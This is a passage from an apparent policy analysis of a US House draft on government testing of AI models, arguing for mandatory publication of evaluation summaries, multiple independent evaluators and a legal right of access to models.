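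A duty to publish makes it harder to suppress a finding. Under the House draft, the director "may" publish an evaluation, so the director can always lawfully withhold it. A stronger law would require a published summary within 60 days and allow the board to withhold only details that would help an attacker. The board would have to disclose that it had withheld details and show the full version to a legislative committee. The draft also lets companies keep the information they supply secret, so the law should exclude test results from that protection. Otherwise a company could block the publication of an unfavourable result.

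Even a well-protected board can make mistakes or soften a result, so more than one evaluator should test the most important models. Two offices under the same president would give limited protection. A university or a foreign institute would be harder for one government to silence, although a government can threaten a university's grants. The House draft would let the US centre share information with similar institutes abroad, except in countries such as China that US law treats as adversaries. Baird also wants the government to require embedded independent reviewers immediately. They could keep working if a president closed the testing centre, provided neither the president nor the company could dismiss them.

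Outside evaluators need access to models, and companies can currently refuse it. A legal right of access would solve this while the law was in force. If a new majority repealed the law, the evaluators would keep their earlier results and test methods, and could still test any model that the public could use or download.
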